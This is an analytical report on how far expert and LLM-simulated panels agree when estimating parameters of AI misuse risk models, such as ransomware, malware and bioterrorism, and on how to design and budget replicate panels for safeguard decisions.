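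In two of the nine models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' estimates implied that current AI reduces the risk. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The LLM predicted that AI tools would sometimes hinder attackers, and its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI estimates, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. Part of the apparent effect of AI therefore came from the change of estimator.

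Lorenz and Fritz repeated both SaferAI studies with two LLMs, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, using a panel of five simulated personas for each. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 percentage points, while Group A and Group B differed by 16.6. Because the two human groups gave different results, GPT-5.1's match with Group A does not show that it reproduced the human result.

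The two LLMs gave very different estimates for the ransomware model. The table shows their final medians for the most capable AI and the product of those medians, which is the number of attacks per year.

| Estimator | Attackers | Attempts per attacker | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Nine human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1, five personas | 27 | 310 | 8,400 |
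| Claude Opus 4.1, five personas | 175 | 900 | 158,000 |

Opus 4.1's figure is 13 times that of the nine-person human panel, whereas Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, tended to give lower quantities than the same panel. The two teams used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, a modeler who replaces people with an LLM cannot assume the error will go in a particular direction.

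The same model produces all five personas' answers, so they are not equivalent to five experts. In the first round, personas on the same LLM differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different LLMs differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen a summary of each other's answers, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between LLMs fell only to 4.4. If the personas were independent, the averages of two five-persona panels would typically differ by about 0.2 points. Changing the LLM moved the answers about twenty times as far. Replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the pilot estimates by only 2 to 3 points, so the descriptions of expertise made little difference.

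Using LLMs from different companies helps make panels more independent, but the LLMs are still trained on much of the same public text and receive the same instructions. This can produce shared errors, as one ransomware question shows. The question sheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000 on average, but it didn't make clear which figure the estimates should start from. The human panel started from $550,000, while four of the five personas on each LLM multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. An analyst who counted the LLMs as two independent panels would have taken their agreement as confirmation. After feedback that its answer was unusually high, the one persona on Opus 4.1 that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000.

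When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten personas gave initial estimates within 6% of $550,000. Simulated panels are a good way to find ambiguous questions before experts spend time on them, because repeating the whole ransomware elicitation cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. Simulated panels can also test how much estimates depend on the wording or on the evidence in a briefing, but they cannot show how much a second group of people would differ from the first.

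Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ice-sheet elicitation with LLM panels. For 2300 with 5°C of warming, the two LLMs' medians differed by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.2 for the Washington and London panels. The comparison is rough because only the human panels used performance weights, but it gives no reason to think that LLM panels agree with each other better than human panels do.

### Specialists and generalist forecasters

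The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study in which the institute put the same questions to 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

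The specialists' median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The Institute describes the generalists' results on these questions as similar. Both groups also expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially and these AI capabilities to arrive in 2030 or later.

Similar answers from such different people are encouraging, but this was not a test of reproducibility. The groups came from different populations, so a gap between them would have measured the effect of panel composition. Two panels of specialists might differ by more or by less. On the timing question, the two groups agreed but made the same mistake, as with the backup pump. Most participants had expected AI to match the top virologists on the test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025.

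The estimates for safeguards are particularly sensitive to small differences between panels. The specialists' median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. Since the baseline was 0.3%, the safeguards cut the added risk by 89%, from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points. If another panel answered 0.5% instead of 0.4% and gave otherwise identical answers, the remaining added risk would double. A model of the risk that remains after safeguards would therefore depend on a difference that few people would call a disagreement.

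The Institute later asked 77 people almost the same question about 2028, but also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median was again 0.3%. This is the closest thing to a repeated estimate in the AI risk literature. However, the Institute had already published the earlier figure, and some people may have answered both questions.

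The exact match was also partly luck. The middle half of the 77 answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If the answers were lognormal, σ would be about 1.7, well above the value of 1 in the earlier examples. Medians of 46 and 77 people would then typically differ by a factor of 1.9, and by a factor of 6 or less in 95% of cases. The real answers were more spread out at the low end, and people's preference for round numbers makes exact matches more likely. For two panels of nine people that averaged the logarithms of their answers, the 95% limit would be a factor of about 38, even without a panel-level term.

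The 77 people were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They also predicted the results of a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with LLMs as well. The superforecasters' median predictions for the share who would complete all three tasks were 8% without LLMs and 16% with them. The virologists' were 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts' were in between. In the trial, 6.6% of novices without LLMs and 5.2% of those with them completed all three.

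The choice of population changed the first estimate almost fourfold. But the implied effect of LLMs was 8 percentage points for one group and 10 for the other, so the groups disagreed mainly about how capable novices are without AI. In relative terms, the superforecasters expected LLMs to double the success rate, while the virologists expected them to raise it by a third. The two groups' estimates of AI's effect would therefore be much closer in a model that adds the effect than in one that multiplies by it.

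Even these gaps could be due to chance. The three groups kept the same order in just over 75% of the researchers' bootstrap samples. None of the differences they tested reached the usual 5% significance level. The smallest p-value was 0.065, for the difference between the virologists and everyone else on success with LLMs. If groups of 17 and 30 are too small to establish a difference this large, groups of five or nine are very unlikely to do so.

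Selecting people by accuracy would also have changed the risk estimate. Parry and colleagues ranked all participants by their accuracy on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 had put the chance of an outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters and none were virologists, so performance weighting could change a panel's result partly by changing which profession has the most influence.

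The gap between populations also depends on the question. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. The gap was smallest for natural pathogens, where the medians were 1% and 0.85%. History provides some guide to natural pandemics but very little to engineered ones, so people forecasting engineered pandemics have to rely more on their general outlook.

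A larger data set could show how much panels drawn from one population differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts and comes with public data. An analyst could randomly draw thirty separate panels of nine from them and compare the results. This would measure only the expert term, because all the experts took part in the same exercise. The study is also about which risks to prioritize rather than the inputs of a safeguard model, and many of its authors took part as experts.

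### Reviewers who had read the estimate

Another way to get a second estimate is to ask the reviewers of a risk model for their own numbers. GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, did this for a model of the risk that individuals or very small groups deliberately cause an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated six parameters, including the number of people with the necessary skills and the number of deaths in an epidemic. Six specialists and five superforecasters then reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. The ranges below are 90% intervals.

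| Yearly risk | Righetti | Median of 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01 to 1%) |
| Chance of an epidemic, with more capable AI | 1.0% (0.15 to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1 to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths, baseline | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Expected deaths, with more capable AI | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

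All the central estimates are within a factor of two of each other, which is very close for quantities whose ranges span a factor of 33 or more. But the reviewers had seen Righetti's figures and evidence and worked with the same six parameters, so a specialist who would have divided the problem differently or started from other historical cases had less opportunity to reach a different answer.

Anchoring alone could account for much of the agreement. Suppose the reviewers would have given a figure ten times lower than Righetti's without reading the report, and reading it moved them three-quarters of the way to Righetti's figure on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gap would be a factor of 1.8, about the same as the gap in the table's second row. The reviewers could also have agreed because the evidence was convincing. The published figures are consistent with both explanations, and only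 estimates from people who had not seen Righetti's could distinguish between them.

The remaining gap could still affect a decision. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths per year at about $100 billion, which meets the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 additional deaths per year, although subtracting one median from another is only approximate. At the same rate, those deaths would be valued at about $50 billion, half the threshold.

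GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* used a similar method for self-spreading malware. Cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance that at least one worm attack in 2026 would cause $10 billion or more in damage. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI gave many more attackers a key technical ability. These respondents were not independent either, because GovAI had given them an interim version of the report. They still disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most, so experts who agree on the size of a risk may not agree on the effect of a safeguard.

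### The judgments in a safety case for safeguards

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends mostly on judgment, apart from the red team's results. The table lists its other main inputs, with the closest available evidence of how much groups disagree about them. Most of this evidence comes from other settings, and some of it from LLMs, so it shows only where disagreement is likely.

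| Input that depends on judgment | Closest comparison between groups |
|---|---|
| How many people try each year | 27, 30 or 175 ransomware attackers, from GPT-5.1, nine people and Opus 4.1 |
| How long attackers persist before giving up | None |
| How real attackers compare with the testers | None |
| Chance of success with AI | 38% or 72% for malware, from two groups in one workshop |
| Chance of success without AI | 8% or 30% for novices in a laboratory, from superforecasters and virologists |
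| Harm per success | Ransoms starting at $165,000 or $550,000, depending on how estimators read the question |

The estimated chance of success without AI is the easiest of these to replace with data, as the laboratory trial did for its three tasks. Estimates of how many people try differ the most.

Attacker persistence may be the parameter that most deserves a second panel, because the safety case relies on delay to deter people. Suppose a safeguard adds three months of work. If half of the remaining attackers give up each month, 12.5% will persist to the end. If it takes two months for half to give up, 35% will persist, or 2.8 times as many. If the developer improves the safeguard so that it adds six months, the two assumptions leave 1.6% and 12.5% of attackers, an eightfold difference. The improved safeguard is better under either assumption, but the estimate of the remaining risk depends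 more on how long attackers are judged to persist.

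## Designing and paying for replicate panels on an AI safeguard model

Anyone planning an expert panel for a safeguard model could run two panels instead of one. By the estimates below, the second panel would add about half to the cost and two weeks to the schedule if both covered only the parameters that matter most.

### Building the comparison

The organizers first need to find the parameters that contribute most to the uncertainty in the result. The factors in the simple safeguard model multiply, so each one's share of that uncertainty is roughly proportional to the square of the width of its range on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a first look at the evidence gives these 90% ranges.

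| Factor | 90% range | Highest / lowest | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 to 250 | 25 | 51% |
| Chance of getting past the safeguard | 7% to 14% | 2 | 2% |
| Chance of then succeeding | 0.5% to 8% | 16 | 38% |
| Harm per success | $50 million to $200 million | 4 | 9% |

Attempts and the chance of success account for nearly 90% of the uncertainty. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest this kind of sensitivity analysis, as well as identifying the parameters on which expert disagreement has the most influence. Both checks are useful because a panel can be confident about a number that another panel would dispute. In the table, the chance of getting past the safeguard has a narrow range because it comes from a red team. How long real attackers persist is far less certain, so a first replication could cover attempts, persistence and the chance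 of success.

Next, the organizers write the briefing and the questions, test them on people who will not serve on a panel, and freeze them. If a panelist later asks what counts as an "attempt", every panel gets the same written answer. This prevents differences in wording from causing a gap between panels, but a misleading briefing can still shift every panel's estimates in the same direction.

The organizers then draw the panels at random from a single pool. The draw should come after people have agreed to take part, since refusals could otherwise unbalance the panels. *Conducting Online Expert panels* followed this order. It contacted 259 people to recruit 119, and did not tell participants how many panels there were. With a random draw, the panels' membership differs only by chance. Both panels still inherit any bias in the pool, so several organizations should nominate candidates.

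Each panel should have its own facilitator. Everyone gives private estimates before meeting the facilitator or the other panelists, so a gap between panels at that stage comes only from who is on each panel. If the panels differ by a factor of 1.5 in the private round and by a factor of 10 at the end, the discussions or the facilitators produced most of the difference. The organizers would need at least four panels to separate those two causes, with two facilitators leading two panels each.

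The panels should run in the same weeks and use the same cutoff date for evidence, so that neither answers with news the other lacked. Members of different panels should agree not to discuss the questions with each other until both panels have finished.

Finally, the organizers publish their comparison plan before anyone answers. It could specify that they will compare medians and 95th percentiles on a logarithmic scale, and that a gap counts as important if replacing one panel's figure with the other's would reverse the decision. It should also say how they will combine the panels and when they will exclude an answer, for example only if two reviewers who do not know which panel it came from agree that the expert misread the question. Without such a plan, the organizers could drop an inconvenient outlier and report agreement.

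### Hours, money and months

Published accounts of elicitations usually describe effort rather than money. For hazard studies, the NRC says that a Level 3 study costs significantly more than a Level 2 study because it involves more people and formal workshops. By contrast, *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a volunteer-based trial of the NRC's general elicitation guidance.

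| Exercise | Participants | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| SSHAC Level 3 hazard study | Teams of at least five, plus four to seven peer reviewers | Three workshops and at least four working meetings |
| SaferAI's ransomware model | Nine experts | 50 best guesses each, made twice; up to a month of part-time work |
| Online panels on quality improvement | 119 people in four panels | Three phases of one week |
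| Small trial of NRC guidance | Six experts, plus two by email | One online workshop of two and a half hours |

The small trial is not a realistic guide to running a safeguard panel. Its organizers sent invitations in June 2022 and held the workshop on July 20, but they were collecting practical knowledge, not numbers. They had no resources for piloting, training or a peer review panel, and each expert had only four or five minutes to answer each request. SaferAI's exercise is closer to what a safeguard model needs. If "part-time" means half-time, a month of part-time work is about 80 hours per expert, which few people would give for free.

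The budget below assumes a smaller task of nine estimates per expert, covering three parameters at three levels of AI capability. All values in the next table are assumptions.

| Item | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Panel size | 12 recruits, of whom 9 finish |
| Time per expert who finishes | 14 hours: 3 for reading and practice, 4.5 for first estimates, 4 for discussion, 1.5 for revision, 1 for checking the record |
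| Time per expert who drops out | 7 hours |
| Staff time for design, piloting and analysis | 600 hours, plus 100 if there is more than one panel |
| Staff time per panel, including the facilitator | 150 hours |
| Pay per hour | $200 for experts, $100 for staff |
| Schedule | 2 months for design, 1 month plus 2 weeks per panel for recruitment, 1 month for the panels, 1 month for analysis |

The dropout rate of 25% is between two published figures. In the online panels, 34% of those who had agreed to take part did not finish, and in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 21% of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. The budget includes payment for the experts because the NRC has found that paying outside specialists helps keep them engaged until the documentation is complete. It also assumes online meetings, which the NRC used to reduce the cost of a 2015 elicitation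 on reactor accidents.

| | One panel | Two panels | Three panels | Five panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts to recruit | 12 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Invitations needed | 26 to 57 | 52 to 115 | 78 to 172 | 131 to 287 |
| Expert hours | 147 | 294 | 441 | 735 |
| Staff hours | 750 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,450 |
| Cost | $104,000 | $159,000 | $203,000 | $292,000 |
| Months | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The lower number of invitations is enough if 46% of people accept, as in the online panels, and the higher number is needed if 21% accept, as in SaferAI's study. The second panel adds about $54,000, and each further panel adds about $44,000. If experts charged $400 an hour, the second panel would add $84,000.

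Two panels are enough to show that a particular decision depends on the choice of experts. With three, the organizers can also see whether one panel is unusual, as with the hysterectomy ratings. Five would suit a research program that wants to estimate between-panel spread for other modelers to use, because three give only a rough estimate.

### A decision that depends on the panel

Suppose a regulator is considering a safeguard against an attack that would cause $10 billion of harm. The safeguard costs $3 million a year, and the regulator's rule requires the safeguard unless its cost exceeds ten times its benefit.

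| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in yearly risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected benefit per year | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Ten times the benefit | $10 million | $1 million |
| Does the rule require the safeguard? | Yes | No |

The break-even point is a reduction of 3 in 100,000. Panel A's estimate is about three times that, and panel B's is about a third of it. If the regulator had hired only one panel, it would have had a clear answer and no sign that the other panel would have given the opposite one.

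With nine experts per panel, σ = 1 and τ = 0.3, about one pair of panels in nine would differ at least tenfold if each panel estimated the reduction directly. If each panel instead estimated four factors with independent errors, and the analyst multiplied them, more than 40% of pairs would do so.

The regulator still has to decide whether to require the safeguard. If it uses the geometric mean of the two estimates, 3.2 in 100,000, ten times the benefit is $3.2 million, and the rule barely requires the safeguard. If it uses the arithmetic mean, 5.5 in 100,000, the figure is $5.5 million, and the rule requires the safeguard by a comfortable margin. The regulator should choose between the two means before seeing the results, because afterwards everyone will know which method favors which side.

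The same example shows when a second panel is worth its cost. Suppose the regulator has only panel A's estimate and, if it hires a second panel, will decide by the geometric mean of the two estimates. The second panel's estimate would be below the break-even point about 20% of the time, but it would bring the geometric mean below that point only about 5% of the time. In those cases, dropping the safeguard would save an average of about $700,000 a year, after subtracting ten times the lost benefit. The second panel is therefore worth about $35,000 a year and would repay its $54,000 cost in about a year and a half.

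If panel A had estimated 4 in 100,000, a second panel would reverse the decision about a third of the time and be worth about $360,000 a year. The second panel would be worth almost nothing if panel A had estimated 1 in 1,000. Organizers should therefore pay for replication when the first estimate is near the limit, and can skip it when the estimate is far from it.

### Reading the results

If the panels agree on the total, the organizers should check whether they also agree on the inputs, since differences can cancel out, as they did for the ice sheets. They should also read the experts' written reasons, because similar numbers are better supported when the panels reach them by different arguments than when both cite the same incident report. If the results are both well above the break-even point or both well below it, the regulator can act without worrying much about who was on the panel,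 although both panels could still be wrong.

When the medians differ, the reasons usually matter more than the size of the gap. If the panels understood a question differently, the organizers should correct it and ask both panels again rather than average the answers to two different questions. If the panels disagree about the world, as SaferAI's two groups did about whether hacking exercises resemble real attacks, averaging is defensible as a temporary measure, but the disagreement also identifies an experiment worth paying for. If one panel is higher on all three parameters, the cause may be its facilitator, its discussion or a few experts who consistently give high estimates.

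The panels' medians can also match while their tails differ. Suppose both panels give a median reduction of 1 in 100,000, but panel A's 95th percentile is 1 in 10,000 and panel B's is 1 in 1,000. If the distributions are lognormal, the means are 2.7 and 50 in 100,000. Ten times the benefit is $2.7 million for panel A and $50 million for panel B, so the rule requires the safeguard under panel B's estimate but not under panel A's. LLNL and EPRI had this problem with their earthquake estimates. The organizers should ask both panels about the extreme case, such as the probability that the safeguard prevents more than 1 attack in 1,000 years, and should check whether the form of the question widened one panel's range.

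### Carrying the spread into the model

A risk model that uses one panel's figures leaves out the possibility that another panel would have given different ones. The analyst can include it by multiplying each simulated value of a parameter by

10^(z × s/√k),

where z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, s is the between-panel standard deviation in base-10 logarithms, and k is the number of panels whose results the analyst has averaged. The experts' own ranges stay as they are.

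The analyst should estimate s from all the replicated parameters together, because one gap gives a very poor estimate. If two panels differ by factors of 10, 2 and 3 on three parameters, the log gaps are 1, 0.30 and 0.48. Their squares sum to 1.32, and dividing by twice the number of parameters gives s² = 0.22, so s = 0.47. With two panels, s/√k is 0.33, which raises the mean of each parameter by a factor of 1.34. Applying this factor to the geometric mean in the worked decision changes the estimated reduction from 3.2 to 4.2 in 100,000.

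The correction always raises the mean, so disagreement between panels will tend to favor requiring a safeguard. A developer could reasonably object, since a badly run elicitation would increase disagreement and so strengthen the case for regulation. The analyst should report the result with and without the correction. If one panel's estimates were higher for every parameter, the analyst should use the same draw of z for all parameters, since independent draws would partly cancel and understate the spread.

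A modeler who can afford only one panel could take s from a published replication on a similar subject and set k to 1. The correction would be rough, but omitting it means assuming that s is zero, which none of the experiments with parallel panels supports.

### Objections to replication

The most practical objection is that there are too few qualified experts. At SaferAI's acceptance rate, two panels would need 115 invitations. The NRC advises that elicitation may not be the best choice when there are too few experts to represent the technical community, and Bojke and colleagues warn that access to experts may be limited in health care. The wider field of AI risk is large, since one study had 272 experts. But they could qualify with two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions, and neither means that they know how ransomware groups work.

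Scarcity of experts is a weaker argument against dividing those who are available. If 18 people agree to serve, one panel of 18 has a standard deviation of 0.38 in the example with σ = 1 and τ = 0.3. The average of two panels of nine has a standard deviation of 0.32, because the errors from two separate discussions partly cancel. Two panels therefore give a better estimate as well as a check on it, unless the smaller groups miss evidence that members of the large one would have shared. Scarcity is a decisive objection for subjects on which only five or six people in the world are qualified.

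Agreement between panels is weaker evidence when all the experts have read the same papers, and replication cannot fix that. But shared sources make disagreement more informative, because differences in evidence are less likely to explain it. The organizers can also test how far experts defer to the briefing. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probability estimates, including three they had falsified along with the rationales, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one person. A replication could test the briefing's influence directly by adding a third panel that receives the questions without the background figures.

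Secrecy is harder to deal with. The best evidence about a safeguard may be a developer's unpublished red-team results, and each extra panel adds nine or more people who could leak them. An investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, shows why withholding evidence makes replication difficult. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's rate of progress, with access to internal data and staff. It concluded that growth in computing power did not explain a recent acceleration, but left the specific evidence out of the public version of its report. If an outside panel working from that version disagreed with METR, nobody could tell whether the panel had judged the evidence differently or had seen less of it.

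One solution is to give both panels the same censored briefing, then show the confidential evidence to one panel that has clearance. The gap between the panels' estimates before this measures reproducibility, and the change in the cleared panel's estimates afterwards shows how much the confidential evidence matters. The organizers can also ask about consequences rather than methods, such as how many groups would attempt an attack if it took a month instead of a year. But some questions about biological weapons may be too dangerous to put to 18 people in any form.

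Another objection is that the money would be better spent on measurement. The NRC generally takes this position, since it treats elicitation as something to use only when data are not available. Whether the objection applies here depends on the parameter. At the assumed rates, $54,000 would buy 540 hours of red-teaming, but the red team's factor contributes only 2% of the uncertainty in the first table. Eliminating that uncertainty would narrow the range of the final result by only about 1% on a logarithmic scale. An experiment that halved the range for the chance of success would narrow it by 15%, so an experiment could easily be the better purchase for that parameter. But nobody can measure how many people will attack a system that has not been released. Murray and colleagues add that red-team results and trials with human participants apply to one AI model and soon go out of date.

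AI can also change between one panel and the next. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its forecasts repeatedly in 2026. In early April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one member's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident.

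Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the contributors now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

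Largely the same people made the August and November forecasts, so the change was mostly a response to new evidence. If one panel had answered in August and a different one in November, an analyst could easily have mistaken this change for poor reproducibility. Running the panels in the same weeks avoids this problem. Asking about a level of capability instead of a date, as Murray and colleagues do, also helps. Those answers remain usable if AI reaches that level early, although they too will become outdated as defenders and attackers adapt.

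The estimates may be out of date by the end of a six-month project. The between-panel spread could remain useful for longer, because it depends on the protocol and on how much experts in the field disagree. But this is a guess, and they may disagree more just after a surprising development.

### Cheaper substitutes

The next table compares the ways of checking a panel's result, using the same assumed rates.

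| Option | Extra cost | Can it reveal effects of discussion and facilitators? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample one panel's answers | $2,000 | No | All the answers come from one discussion |
| Split one panel into two groups | $25,000 | Only large ones | Very small groups |
| Second panel on three key parameters | $54,000 | Yes | Does not test the rest of the model |
| Second panel on the whole model | $193,000 | Yes | 80 hours of work per expert |

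Resampling takes perhaps 20 hours of staff time, and organizers should do it regardless. Panels of LLM-simulated experts are also cheap, but neither method can show how another group of people would have answered.

Splitting one panel is the best option for organizers who cannot recruit more experts. They divide the nine people at random into groups of five and four before any discussion and give each group its own facilitator. In SaferAI's malware workshop, a single discussion might have hidden the disagreement that the split revealed. In the example with σ = 1 and τ = 0.3, splitting also reduces the standard deviation of the combined estimate from 0.45 to 0.40. But even with no panel-level effect, estimates from groups this small would differ by up to a factor of about 20 in 95% of cases, so the comparison can detect only very large differences. One dropout can also leave a group with too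 few people for a useful discussion.

Having a second panel estimate only the key parameters costs less than a third as much as replicating the whole model and covers most of the uncertainty. But people may answer differently when they see only part of a model. Murray and colleagues keep the same experts for every parameter because estimating one helps them estimate the others. To make the comparison fair, the first panel should answer the key questions before it sees the remaining ones. Even then, both panels would be working within a model somebody else designed, so replicating three parameters cannot show whether other experts would have divided the attack into different steps. Asking each panel to sketch its own version of the attack before it sees the organizers' model would be a cheap way to find out.
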